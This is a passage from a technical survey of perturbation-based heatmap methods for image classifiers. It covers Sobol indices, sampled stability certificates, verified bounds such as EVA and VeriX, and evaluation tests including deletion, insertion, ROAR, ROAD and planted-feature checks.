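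Another possible assumption is smoothness, for example that hiding or revealing one patch never changes the score by more than 0.02. If the complete photograph scores 0.90, every image with at most 20 hidden patches must then score at least 0.50, so one query establishes a minimum score for about 13% of all 2⁴⁹ masks. In the robin photograph, however, hiding the patch with the eye lowered the score by 0.15, which refutes the assumption. Finding only small changes would have made it more plausible without proving it.

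Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for small changes to pixels. They assume that a model is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than L times the largest change in any feature. The investigator draws random inputs within the permitted range and checks whether any of them changes the output. For p features, the probability of detecting an effect of at least ε within a range δ after n queries is given as

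1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ

Their example uses a ten-pixel watermark, a model with L = 1, a 5% change in the pixels and a 1% effect on the output. They say roughly 20,000 queries detect the effect more than 90% of the time, and the formula gives about 22,000.

Even this may be too optimistic, because the formula counts the whole neighbourhood in which the effect is noticeable. If the effect peaks in a corner of the permitted range, only 1/2¹⁰ of that neighbourhood lies inside the range, and the same detection rate would take about 22 million queries. Even without this correction, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁹ queries for 49 features, which is more than the number of on/off masks. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that no other way of choosing the queries can do much better in the worst case. Smoothness alone therefore helps little when many features can change together. L may also be large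 for real networks, as the effect of the fine swirls in the espresso photograph suggests.

Limits on how patches interact help far more. If patches never interact, the score is a constant plus one number per patch, and the 50 masks of a one-at-a-time test determine all 5.6 × 10¹⁴ scores. If patches interact only in pairs, there are 1 + 49 + 1,176 = 1,226 unknown numbers, which can be found by hiding each patch alone and each pair together. If only neighbouring patches interact, counting diagonal neighbours, the number of unknowns falls to 206. If any three patches can also interact, it rises to 19,650.

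Some existing methods exploit structure in this way. Covert and colleagues mention TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values without going through every subset, and two methods that speed up the calculation for structured data such as images. The structure of a neural network is harder to know. A bird's head and tail may jointly affect the classifier's output even when they are half the picture apart, and the "compositional" decisions that Jiang described depend on many patches at once. Even the small classifier "(a and b) or (c and d)" needs a term for all four patches together, because a formula with only the two pairs would give 1 + 1 = 2 for the complete image instead of 1.

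Investigators can test such an assumption before relying on it by fitting the pairwise formula to one set of masks, using it to predict the classifier's scores for new random masks, and comparing the predictions with the actual scores. If all 8,000 predictions are within 0.05 of the actual scores, the formula probably describes masks drawn in that way well. The predictions could still be off by more than 0.05 for up to 0.0375% of those masks, and the comparison covers nearly complete images only if the investigator deliberately includes them.

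## Can untested perturbations be searched or bounded?

An investigator who cannot try every mask can choose carefully which ones to test, estimate how often the untested ones would change the prediction, or calculate bounds on the score that hold for all of them. Stronger guarantees take more computation, and the strongest ones described here are for fairly small networks.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how the inputs of a physical or economic model affect its output. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) applied them to image classifiers in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. Their masks have 11 by 11 cells, and each cell takes a value between 0 and 1 that fades its pixels towards a constant colour. They call this "inpainting", although it doesn't use a generative model. The classifier's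 score varies from mask to mask, and the method works out how much of that variance each cell accounts for.

Every cell gets two numbers. With f for the score and Mᵢ for the value of cell i, they are

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Mᵢ]) / Var(f)

total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all cells except i)] / Var(f)

The first-order index for cell i measures how much the score, averaged over the other cells, varies with cell i. The total index measures how much the score varies with cell i when the other cells are fixed, averaged over many settings of those cells. It therefore includes every interaction involving cell i. If a cell doesn't interact with any other, its two indices are equal.

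The photograph with two robins scores 0.90 if at least one bird is visible and 0.01 otherwise. If each bird is visible half the time, each has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The difference of 1/3 is the share of the variance that comes from the two birds jointly.

The total index shows that a cell interacts with others, but not which ones. In the four-patch example, "(a and b) or (c and d)" and "(a and c) or (b and d)" give every patch the same first-order index, 1/7, and the same total index, 8/21. An index for pairs would distinguish the two classifiers, because the pair a and b accounts for 1/7 of the variance in the first and only 1/63 in the second. But a mask of 121 cells has 7,260 pairs, and the maps show only the single-cell indices. Comparing a first-order map with a total map can still be useful. For a photograph of cats, Fel and colleagues conclude that the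 ear tufts mattered to ResNet50V2 only in combination with an eye.

To estimate the indices, the program draws two sets of N masks, A and B. For each cell i, it makes a third set, C⁽ⁱ⁾, by copying A and replacing only cell i with its value from B. Masks A and C⁽ⁱ⁾ then differ in one cell, so any difference between their scores is due to that cell. The estimate of the total index is

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) · Σ (f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² / Var(f)

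The factor 1/2 appears because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance. The first-order index comes from comparing B with C⁽ⁱ⁾, which share only cell i.

With d cells, this takes N(d + 2) queries. Fel and colleagues used N = 32 and d = 121, for a total of 3,936 queries, about half of the 8,000 they used for RISE. So few masks per cell can be enough partly because the program takes them from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which spreads points more evenly than independent random draws would.

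On ResNet50V2, the Sobol maps averaged a slightly better deletion score than RISE (0.121 versus 0.127; lower is better). With 492 queries, their score was 0.151. The Sobol maps also stabilized after fewer queries than the RISE maps. Using 7 by 7 masks on EfficientNet, Fel and colleagues compared each method's maps with the map it produced after 10,000 queries. At 7,000 queries, the rank correlation was 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE, so RISE maps can still change noticeably at around the number of queries people normally use.

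Variance does not show the direction of an effect, so a cell that lowers the score can get as high a value as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version that multiplies each total index by the sign of the score drop from ordinary occlusion.

Sobol indices also depend on how the masks are drawn. In a test on film reviews, hiding one word at a time did better than Sobol indices. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the Sobol masks, which removed half the words on average. When they removed far fewer words, the two methods did about equally well. Like RISE, the Sobol method estimates an average over one distribution of masks and gives no guarantee about any particular mask outside the sample.

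### Certificates from random samples

A statistical certificate is an estimate, with a known margin of error, of how often a prediction stays the same under a given kind of change. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies such certificates to regions that a heatmap marks as important. In one example, the part of a photograph that LIME selected was enough for a vision transformer to answer "loggerhead sea turtle", but revealing three more patches changed the answer to "coral reef".

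They divide each image into 196 patches, keep the 49 with the highest importance and hide the rest. The *stability rate* at radius r is the probability that the label stays the same when a random set of at most r further patches appears, with every such set equally likely. The program draws N of these sets, queries the classifier on each, and reports the share that keep the label. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, this share is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

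N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Jin and colleagues set both ε and δ to 0.1, which gives N = 150. The estimate is then within ten percentage points of the true rate with 90% confidence. N does not depend on the number of patches or the size of the network, and the method needs only the classifier's outputs.

If every sampled set keeps the label, the condition becomes N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), which requires only 22 samples for the same ε and δ. If all 150 sampled sets keep the label, we can say with 90% confidence that at most about 1.5% of all the sets change it. The reasoning is the same as for the label "hawk" in the previous section.

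Jin and colleagues say this result certifies "hard" stability, which they define as having no exceptions, but the sample cannot establish that. With 147 hidden patches, there are 529,544 ways to reveal at most three, and 1.5% of them is about 8,000.

Drawing every set with equal probability also means that the most numerous set sizes dominate the sample. Nearly 98% of the sets of at most three patches contain exactly three, so a sample of 150 has only about a 4% chance of including a single-patch addition. An investigator could test all 147 of these additions directly. At a radius of 100, most sets contain about 73 patches. The rate for that radius therefore describes images with about 122 of the 196 patches visible, and the sample almost never includes images that are closer to complete. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which measures the rate separately for each number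 of added patches and reports the lowest.

A high stability rate doesn't show that the region supports the original prediction. The definition compares each new label with the label of the masked image, not the label of the complete photograph. If the classifier labels the 49 patches "maze" and still gives that label as more patches appear, the region counts as stable, whatever the label of the complete photograph. The investigator should first check that the region is sufficient.

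Jin and colleagues tested a vision transformer, ResNet50 and ResNet18 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Regions chosen by LIME and SHAP were more stable than those chosen by two gradient-based methods, and all four methods did better than random patches. Regions that largely overlapped could still have very different stability rates.

An earlier method, from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), rules out exceptions completely, but it does so for a modified classifier. The smoothed classifier's score is the average of the original scores over random masks that keep each patch with probability λ. A newly revealed patch is visible in only a share λ of these masks, so it can change any class score by at most λ. If r patches appear, the leading class can lose at most rλ and the runner-up can gain at most rλ. The label is therefore safe as long as

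r < (leading score − second score) / (2λ)

With λ = 0.25, even a perfect lead of 1 allows no more than two patches. Smaller values of λ allow more, but they hide more of each image, and Jin and colleagues found that this heavy smoothing makes the classifier considerably less accurate. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, reduced accuracy only slightly and generally raised the stability rate. They explain this by showing algebraically that smoothing multiplies an interaction that requires k patches to be visible together by λᵏ, so at λ = 0.5 a three-patch interaction shrinks to an eighth of its size.

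### Bounds that cover every perturbation in a set

Verified perturbation analysis obtains guarantees for the original network by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose one unit computes x₁ − 2·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixels that can each take any value from 0 to 1. Its output is at most 1, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and at least −2, when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Two calculations therefore bound the output to [−2, 1] for infinitely many pairs of pixel values.

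Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The range becomes [0, 1] and serves as an input range for the next layer. Repeating this layer by layer gives a lower and an upper bound for every class score. If the pixels of a hidden patch may take any value, the bounds cover a grey or black fill, noise, a blurred copy and anything a generative model could generate there.

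The bounds are always valid, but they can be much too wide. Let h be the output of the unit above after ReLU, and suppose a unit in the next layer computes x₁ − h. Both x₁ and h lie in [0, 1], so the calculation gives [−1, 1]. The true range is [0, 1], because h cannot exceed x₁. The calculated range is too wide because it doesn't account for x₁ and h depending on the same pixel, and such errors can build up over many layers. More precise methods bound each unit with linear functions of its inputs, which preserves some of this dependence but takes longer.

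Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, turn such bounds into a heatmap. Their method, EVA, allows every pixel to change by at most ε. It calculates the "adversarial overlap", which is the highest upper bound of any other class minus the lower bound of the predicted class. If the overlap is zero or negative, no permitted change can put another class ahead. The importance of a patch u is the amount by which the overlap falls when the patch must keep its original pixels:

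EVA(u) = overlap with every pixel free − overlap with u fixed

Suppose that when all pixels are free to change, the score for "robin" cannot fall below 0.40 and the score for "hawk" cannot rise above 0.70. The two ranges can then overlap by 0.30. If the head stays fixed, "robin" cannot fall below 0.65 and "hawk" cannot rise above 0.45, so the overlap is −0.20. Fixing the head reduces the overlap by 0.50, and this is the value assigned to the head. The negative overlap also proves that, with the head fixed, no permitted change to the rest of the picture can make "hawk" score higher than "robin".

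The set of perturbations can be large. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, ε was 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this set contains every image made by filling any mask with mid-grey, along with infinitely many others.

The heatmap is approximate even when the whole set is covered, because each importance value is the difference between two upper limits. Either limit may be loose, so the true difference can be larger or smaller. Fel and colleagues prove that EVA gives the highest ranks to the pixels needed for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The proof assumes that there is only one such change and uses the exact overlap, whereas the program has only bounds on that overlap. Tighter bounds gave better maps on MNIST, where the average deletion score improved from 0.148 with simple ranges to 0.089 with the most precise combination of methods.

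They also tried replacing the bounds with random sampling. Sampling gave a worse deletion score on both datasets (0.101 on MNIST, and 0.184 compared with 0.164 on CIFAR-10), but on CIFAR-10 it did slightly better on two of the other three measures. Sampling also took more than ten times as long, so speed was a clearer advantage of the bounds than map quality on these small networks.

The MNIST network had five fully connected layers with 490 units in total. The CIFAR-10 network had three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and was 75% accurate. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the verified calculation was too demanding, so Fel and colleagues used a hybrid method:

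1. Draw random perturbations and run them through the network up to its penultimate layer, which has 4,096 units.
2. Record the smallest and largest value each unit takes.
3. Treat these values as ranges and calculate bounds from there to the class scores.

An untested perturbation may push a unit outside its recorded range, so the resulting bounds can be wrong. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this version gives up the theoretical guarantee. The formal calculation covers only a small final part of VGG16, which makes the method closer to random sampling than to verification. It took 6,454 seconds to produce 100 explanations, compared with 1,215 for RISE.

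### Pixels that guarantee the prediction

A logic-based explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of pixels that, if they keep their values, guarantee the same label whatever values the other pixels take. No smaller part of the set has this property. By contrast, a sufficient region, as defined earlier, has to preserve the prediction only with one stated fill.

This stronger requirement rules out reversals like the one in the ladybug photograph. A logic-based explanation already covers the original values of the free pixels, so revealing them cannot change the label.

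Kelly and Chockler note that logic-based explanations can be computed effectively only for monotonic or linear models. Their own causal definitions test a chosen set of contexts instead. Early work on logic-based explanations of neural networks handled very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units that distinguished two handwritten digits.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, made the problem more manageable by limiting how far the free pixels may move. Their program, VeriX, looks for a set of pixels A such that changing every other pixel by up to ε never alters the prediction. It works through the image one pixel at a time:

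1. Start with no free pixels.
2. Take the next pixel and ask a verification program whether any permitted change to this pixel and the already free ones could alter the label.
3. If the verifier proves that none can, add the pixel to the free set.
4. If the verifier finds a change that does, put the pixel in the explanation and save the altered image as a counterexample.

One pass over the pixels is enough, because a pixel kept in the explanation never needs to be rechecked. It was kept because freeing it together with the pixels already free could change the label. The free set only grows after that, so the same counterexample remains possible at the end. Carter and colleagues' backward selection did not guarantee this.

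VeriX produces a minimal explanation, but a smaller one may exist. The size of the explanation depends on the order in which VeriX checks the pixels, which is from least to most sensitive, measured by changing one pixel at a time. On MNIST, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with LIME and with Anchors, a 2018 method that searches for image segments that almost always preserve the prediction. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign photographs.

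| Method | MNIST: pixels | MNIST: seconds | GTSRB: pixels | GTSRB: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 | 558 | 26 |
| LIME | 433 | 9 | 453 | 8 |

The VeriX explanations are smaller, but they guarantee the label only when the free pixels change by no more than 5% on MNIST and 0.5% on the traffic signs. A change of 0.5% is hardly visible and much smaller than the change made by hiding a pixel. The result shows that the label stays the same under slight changes outside the 357 pixels, but it doesn't show that those pixels are enough to recognise the sign.

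The same difference affects the paper's robustness comparison. Wu and colleagues placed each Anchors explanation on up to 1,000 other images from the same dataset. Only 37 of 100 explanations for MNIST and 15 of 100 for GTSRB kept the label every time. The table lists VeriX as 100% robust, but that figure refers to the small changes VeriX itself uses, while Anchors was tested on completely new backgrounds. The test shows that Anchors' regions are often not sufficient with other fills, but not that VeriX's regions would do better.

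For one handwritten "0", a limit of 1% left every pixel free, so the explanation was empty. As the limit rises, fewer pixels remain free. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the largest limit at which it is still free, so the user can see how much the explanation depends on the limit.

VeriX can also identify evidence that a keep-only test misses. MNIST digits are white on a black background. The explanation for a "2" included some black background pixels because white marks there could have turned it into a "0" or a "3". A test with a black fill would treat these pixels as irrelevant.

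One network estimated a plane's distance from the centre line of a taxiway using pictures of 27 by 54 pixels. The explanations included the centre line, but also the bottom middle of the picture, even when no line was there. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network uses both the presence and the absence of the line.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which improves the method in two main ways. It orders the pixels by calculated bounds on the score, which account for the permitted size of the changes. It also tests groups of pixels together, so a single check can replace hundreds if half the image can be free at once. These changes reduced the size of explanations by 38% on GTSRB and the running time by 90% on MNIST. Wu and colleagues also report that explanation size helps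 to detect wrong predictions and out-of-distribution images.

### What limits verification

Each step of VeriX requires a proof about the whole network. For networks built from ReLU units, this kind of check is NP-complete, which means a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known algorithm can quickly decide in every case whether one exists. VeriX limits each check to 300 seconds. If the verifier cannot decide, VeriX adds the pixel to the explanation, which keeps the guarantee valid but may make the explanation larger than necessary.

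A faster verifier that relies only on bounds has the same effect. On MNIST, it reduced the average time from 175 to 106 seconds but increased the explanation from 181 to 331 pixels. On GTSRB, where the permitted changes were smaller, explanations grew only from 357 to 385 pixels, but the verifier saved no time.

The difficulty depends on what may appear in the hidden area. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) asked whether a rectangle placed anywhere in an image can change the label given by a network whose units output only +1 or −1.

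If every pixel in the rectangle can take its own value, the problem is NP-complete. Goyal and Dutta prove this by translating logical formulas into networks. Each variable becomes a pixel, bright for true and dark for false, and the network changes its answer only if the pixels make the formula true. A fast method for finding such a rectangle would therefore also decide whether a formula can be true at all, which is a famously hard problem. The proof uses a rectangle that covers the entire image and a network built for the purpose, so small rectangles on ordinary networks may be easier.

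If all the pixels in the rectangle must have the same colour c, the search becomes manageable. For a fixed position, the input to unit k in the first hidden layer is mₖ·c + qₖ, with constants mₖ and qₖ. This is linear in c, so it crosses zero at most once, at c = −qₖ/mₖ, and the unit can switch between +1 and −1 only there. Between neighbouring crossing points, no first-layer unit changes, so nothing later in the network changes either. A first layer with 100 units has at most 100 crossing points, which divide the range of colours into at most 101 intervals. Testing every crossing point and one colour from each interval therefore covers every possible shade in at most 201 queries per position.

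Goyal and Dutta list only the crossing points and one value below the lowest as test colours, so they can miss an interval. If a unit's input falls as the colour value c rises, the unit still outputs +1 at the crossing point and switches just above it. Adding a colour from each interval fixes this without changing the main result.

The argument relies on units that output only two values and on greyscale images, where one number describes the fill. In a ReLU network, the outputs keep changing between crossing points, and later layers can add more crossing points. Still, this is a rare case where an investigator can settle a claim about infinitely many perturbations with a modest number of queries, because they know enough about the network's structure to choose them.

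For large image classifiers, such as those trained on ImageNet, it is currently much easier to estimate how often revealing more patches changes a label than to prove that it never does. Jin and colleagues' 2025 certificates work on ResNet50 and a vision transformer with 150 queries per region and radius, but they allow for exceptions. EVA's full guarantee applied only to the two small networks, and VeriX was slow even on handwritten digits and traffic signs.

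## How can a heatmap be checked?

Most heatmaps come without the certificates or bounds just described. They also can't be checked directly, because nobody knows the true importance of every pixel to an ordinary network. Researchers instead hide the pixels ranked highest in the heatmap, train new networks without those pixels, plant a feature whose role they know, or compare the heatmap with the outline of an object.

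The easiest check is to make the map again. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 32,768 masks per run, about four times the usual number. Only 389 photographs had maps that were similar enough across the three runs to pass. The cut-off was partly a matter of judgement, so the exact figure means little, but some photographs clearly need more masks than people normally use. One of the photographs that failed showed several goldfish. Brunke and colleagues suggest that masks showing half the picture almost always left a fish visible, so the scores hardly varied. The maps became consistent when each mask showed only about a tenth of the picture.

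A map can also be stable because it hardly depends on the picture. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) studied networks that classify defect patterns on silicon wafers. For one convolutional network, Grad-CAM put nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer. For another, DenseNet121, the blobs also stayed in nearly the same places, and the maps were the most stable of all when the wafer was slightly rotated or shifted. A map that looks the same for every defect cannot explain why the network chose one label over another.

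### Deletion and insertion

The most common test hides pixels in the order in which the heatmap ranks them. Petsiuk and colleagues call it deletion, and it works like this:

1. Run the classifier on the complete image and record the score.
2. Replace a fixed number of the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour and record the new score.
3. Hide the next pixels in the ranking, keep the earlier ones hidden, and repeat until no original pixels remain.
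4. Plot the score against the hidden share of the image and measure the area under the curve.

A small area means the score fell early, which counts in the map's favour. Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and a large area counts as good.

Suppose a heatmap ranks four patches, and hiding them in that order gives scores of 0.90, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01. Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, and its height is the average of the scores at its two ends. The area is

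(0.70 + 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.03) / 4 = 0.30

If another heatmap's order gives 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.01, the area is 0.53, so the first map does better. The area is the average score over the whole process.

Petsiuk and colleagues reported these averages for ResNet50 on ImageNet in 2018:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
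| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

The order was the same on VGG16. RISE used 8,000 queries per image, compared with 1,000 for LIME and about 440 for the sliding square, so the table doesn't show which method would do best with the same number of queries.

The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant colour because blurring a small area hides too little. The insertion test starts from a blurred image because pixels restored to a plain canvas can form a misleading shape. Starting from a blurred image also raised every method's insertion score.

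The test is still used under several names. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls it pixel-flipping and also treats a small area as a sign of a good explanation.

### What one order of removal can miss

A deletion curve for a photograph with n patches uses only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible masks, one for each number of hidden patches from 0 to n. For example, it uses 50 masks for a photograph with 49 patches.

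The deletion score can be equally poor whether the top-ranked patches form a sufficient region or have no effect at all. Suppose a heatmap for the four-patch classifier "(a and b) or (c and d)" ranks the patches a, b, c, d. Hiding them in that order gives yes, yes, yes, no, no, which is an area of 0.625 if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A classifier that needs c and d and ignores a and b gives the same curve.

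Insertion distinguishes these two classifiers, since revealing a and b is enough for the first but not for the second. But for "(a and b) or (c and d)", the two tests favour opposite rankings, because the quickest way to produce the label is to reveal one complete pair, and the quickest way to remove it is to delete one patch from each pair. A ranking that begins with a complete pair gets 0.625 on both tests, which is the best possible insertion score and the worst possible deletion score. A ranking that begins with one patch from each pair gets 0.375 on both, which is the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. When the two tests disagree about a map, the cause may therefore be the classifier's structure rather than a fault in the map.

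Averages over many images also give more weight to confident predictions, as Brunke and colleagues point out. If the complete image scores 0.40 and hiding pixels never raises the score, the deletion area cannot exceed 0.40, however bad the map is. An image that starts at 0.90 leaves much more room for methods to differ.

### Did the score fall because of the missing content?

The deletion test also shares a weakness with the methods it is used to check. RISE finds places where setting pixels to zero lowers the class score, and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero. Under the missingness bias described earlier, grey areas can push the classifier towards "crossword puzzle". A map that marks the places where grey lowers the class score most would then get a good deletion result. That result correctly describes the effect of grey pixels, but it is weak evidence that the hidden content mattered.

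In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this problem can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

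A fast initial fall can also come from a few pixels to which the network is unusually sensitive. The 2020 review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes a deletion test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 that filled the deleted areas with simple inpainting. The score fell fastest at first with Integrated Gradients, but the curve then levelled off. The review connects this behaviour with adversarial examples and notes that occlusion did not encounter them.

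*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing the curve with two others for the same image, one from a random order and one from an order found by searching directly for the fastest fall. A map that does no better than the random order fails the test. The search shows roughly how good a score is possible, but the order it finds may exploit the fill, so it shares the test's weakness.

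Balasubramanian and Feizi found that scattered holes can do more damage than hiding the most important patches, so even the random order needs care as a control. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) therefore treats the isolation of pixels and the loss of their information as two separate causes of the fall. A fairer control would hide a region of the same size and shape in a random place.

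### When the fill changes the winner

Changing the fill can reverse a comparison between two heatmaps. Brunke and colleagues compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map for a photograph of a flamingo, hiding one pixel at a time. One map did better with a constant fill and the other with blur. With blur, RISE also beat Grad-CAM when the most important pixels were hidden first but lost when the least important were hidden first. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often reversals happen.

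Jia and colleagues found a similar reversal in averages over 198 wafer images. They paired each of four networks with an explanation method suited to its design. For the vision transformer ViT-Tiny, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers into one map. The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Network and method | Zero fill | Blur fill |
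|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Zero means "no wafer here" in these images, so Jia and colleagues consider it the more natural way to remove a defect. Blurring a compact group of failed chips may leave enough of the group for the network to recognise. This is a good reason to prefer zero for wafers, but not for photographs, where zero has no such meaning. The comparison also mixes the quality of the map with the network's response to blank areas, because a network that performs badly on images with blank areas will get low deletion scores with almost any map.

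RISE's scores in the same study depended heavily on the dataset. On the wafers, it scored between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four networks, better than any of the methods in the table. On photographs of industrial products, where the networks had to tell defective items from good ones, its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, and Grad-CAM did better for three of the four networks. One possible reason is that a blank patch on a carpet or a metal nut looks like a defect itself, so hiding pixels keeps the score for "defective" high. Using finer masks did not solve the problem.

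A ranking of methods therefore holds for a particular fill, order of removal, dataset and network. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares methods across several settings. A method that ranks highest in most of them is a better default, although it can still fail on a given image.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to remove the effect of unfamiliar images by training new networks on them. Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

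1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

If a heatmap is good, blanking the pixels it ranks highest and training new networks on the altered images should make accuracy fall quickly. The blank pixels are no longer unusual inputs, because the new networks were trained on images that contain them.

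Retraining after removing features was first tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. The test used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly as features were removed, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and the useful ones started to go.

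The full experiment covered 18 explanation methods and three collections of photographs. With five networks for each altered training set, the total was 1,350. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level, and no better than a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a picture without using the network. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random. The study did not include occlusion, LIME or RISE.

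The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. In the chocolate sauce photograph described earlier, GoogLeNet relied on the spoon. Suppose the heatmaps correctly mark spoons and the program removes them from every picture. A new network can learn to recognise the jars instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, and ROAR would then give correct maps a poor result. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same point more generally, noting that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

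Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, they say, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information. Such redundancy is common in photographs, so a poor ROAR result doesn't show that a heatmap of one network is wrong.

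*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that new networks can also learn from the positions of the holes. This leak through the mask's shape, described earlier, can keep accuracy high and so make a good map look bad.

### ROAD: a less visible fill

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD ("remove and debias") to make hidden pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. Some of those neighbours may also be hidden, so ROAD solves the equations for all the hidden pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

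The new fill was tested on eight gradient-based methods, using CIFAR-10. With a constant colour instead, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of the methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01 after retraining. Of the four methods shown, one ranked last in the first test and best in the second. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

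The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 for the constant colour. When the least important were removed first, the correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.09. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original network, which answers the objection that retraining tests a different model. It took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

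Agreement between tests is useful but doesn't prove that the rankings are right, because two tests can share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred existing heatmaps, or replaced each value with the highest value nearby, and ran the tests again. These changes use only the map, so they can't add information about the network. Yet in 81 comparisons, blurring the map improved the average result 76 times for ROAR and 78 times for ROAD, though some of the differences were small.

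The likely cause is that a smooth map removes connected areas. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when one random rectangle covering half the picture was removed. Scattered gaps leave traces of every part of the bird, while a rectangle can remove the whole head. Neither mask contains any information about what a network uses, so a large fall in accuracy after retraining is weaker evidence for a map than Hooker and colleagues suggest.

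This bias probably favours many perturbation methods, since RISE and Fong and colleagues' optimisation use smooth masks by design. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which Fong and colleagues' masks and Grad-CAM did slightly better than a method with finer maps. Once smoothed, the finer maps did equally well. The same bias may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues observed seem to remove whole objects.

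Song and colleagues also use an example with a two-pixel image to show that a map can do well on ROAR without describing any network. Suppose the correct label depends only on the first pixel. A map that always ranks that pixel higher, whichever network it is meant to explain, gets the best possible ROAR result, even though it would be wrong for a network that had learned to use the second pixel.

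### Planting the answer

A better-controlled test uses a network trained to rely on a known feature. Suppose an investigator puts a small yellow sticker on some of the training photographs, whatever they show, and labels every photograph with a sticker "goldfish". The trained network then labels a photograph of a dog "dog" without the sticker and "goldfish" with it. The two versions differ only in the sticker, so the sticker caused the change. A heatmap for "goldfish" should therefore mark the sticker, and a map that marks only the dog is wrong.

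This test avoids much of the trouble with fills, because the photograph without the sticker is an ordinary photograph. It also examines the network itself rather than a retrained copy. But a bright sticker has sharp edges, so an edge filter may mark it too. A method has to outperform that filter before its success counts as evidence that its heatmaps reveal something about the network.

A method that finds a sticker may not find other features. A sliding square about the size of the sticker is almost ideal for finding it, but could still miss two robins when either alone is enough for the label, or a tint that covers the whole picture.

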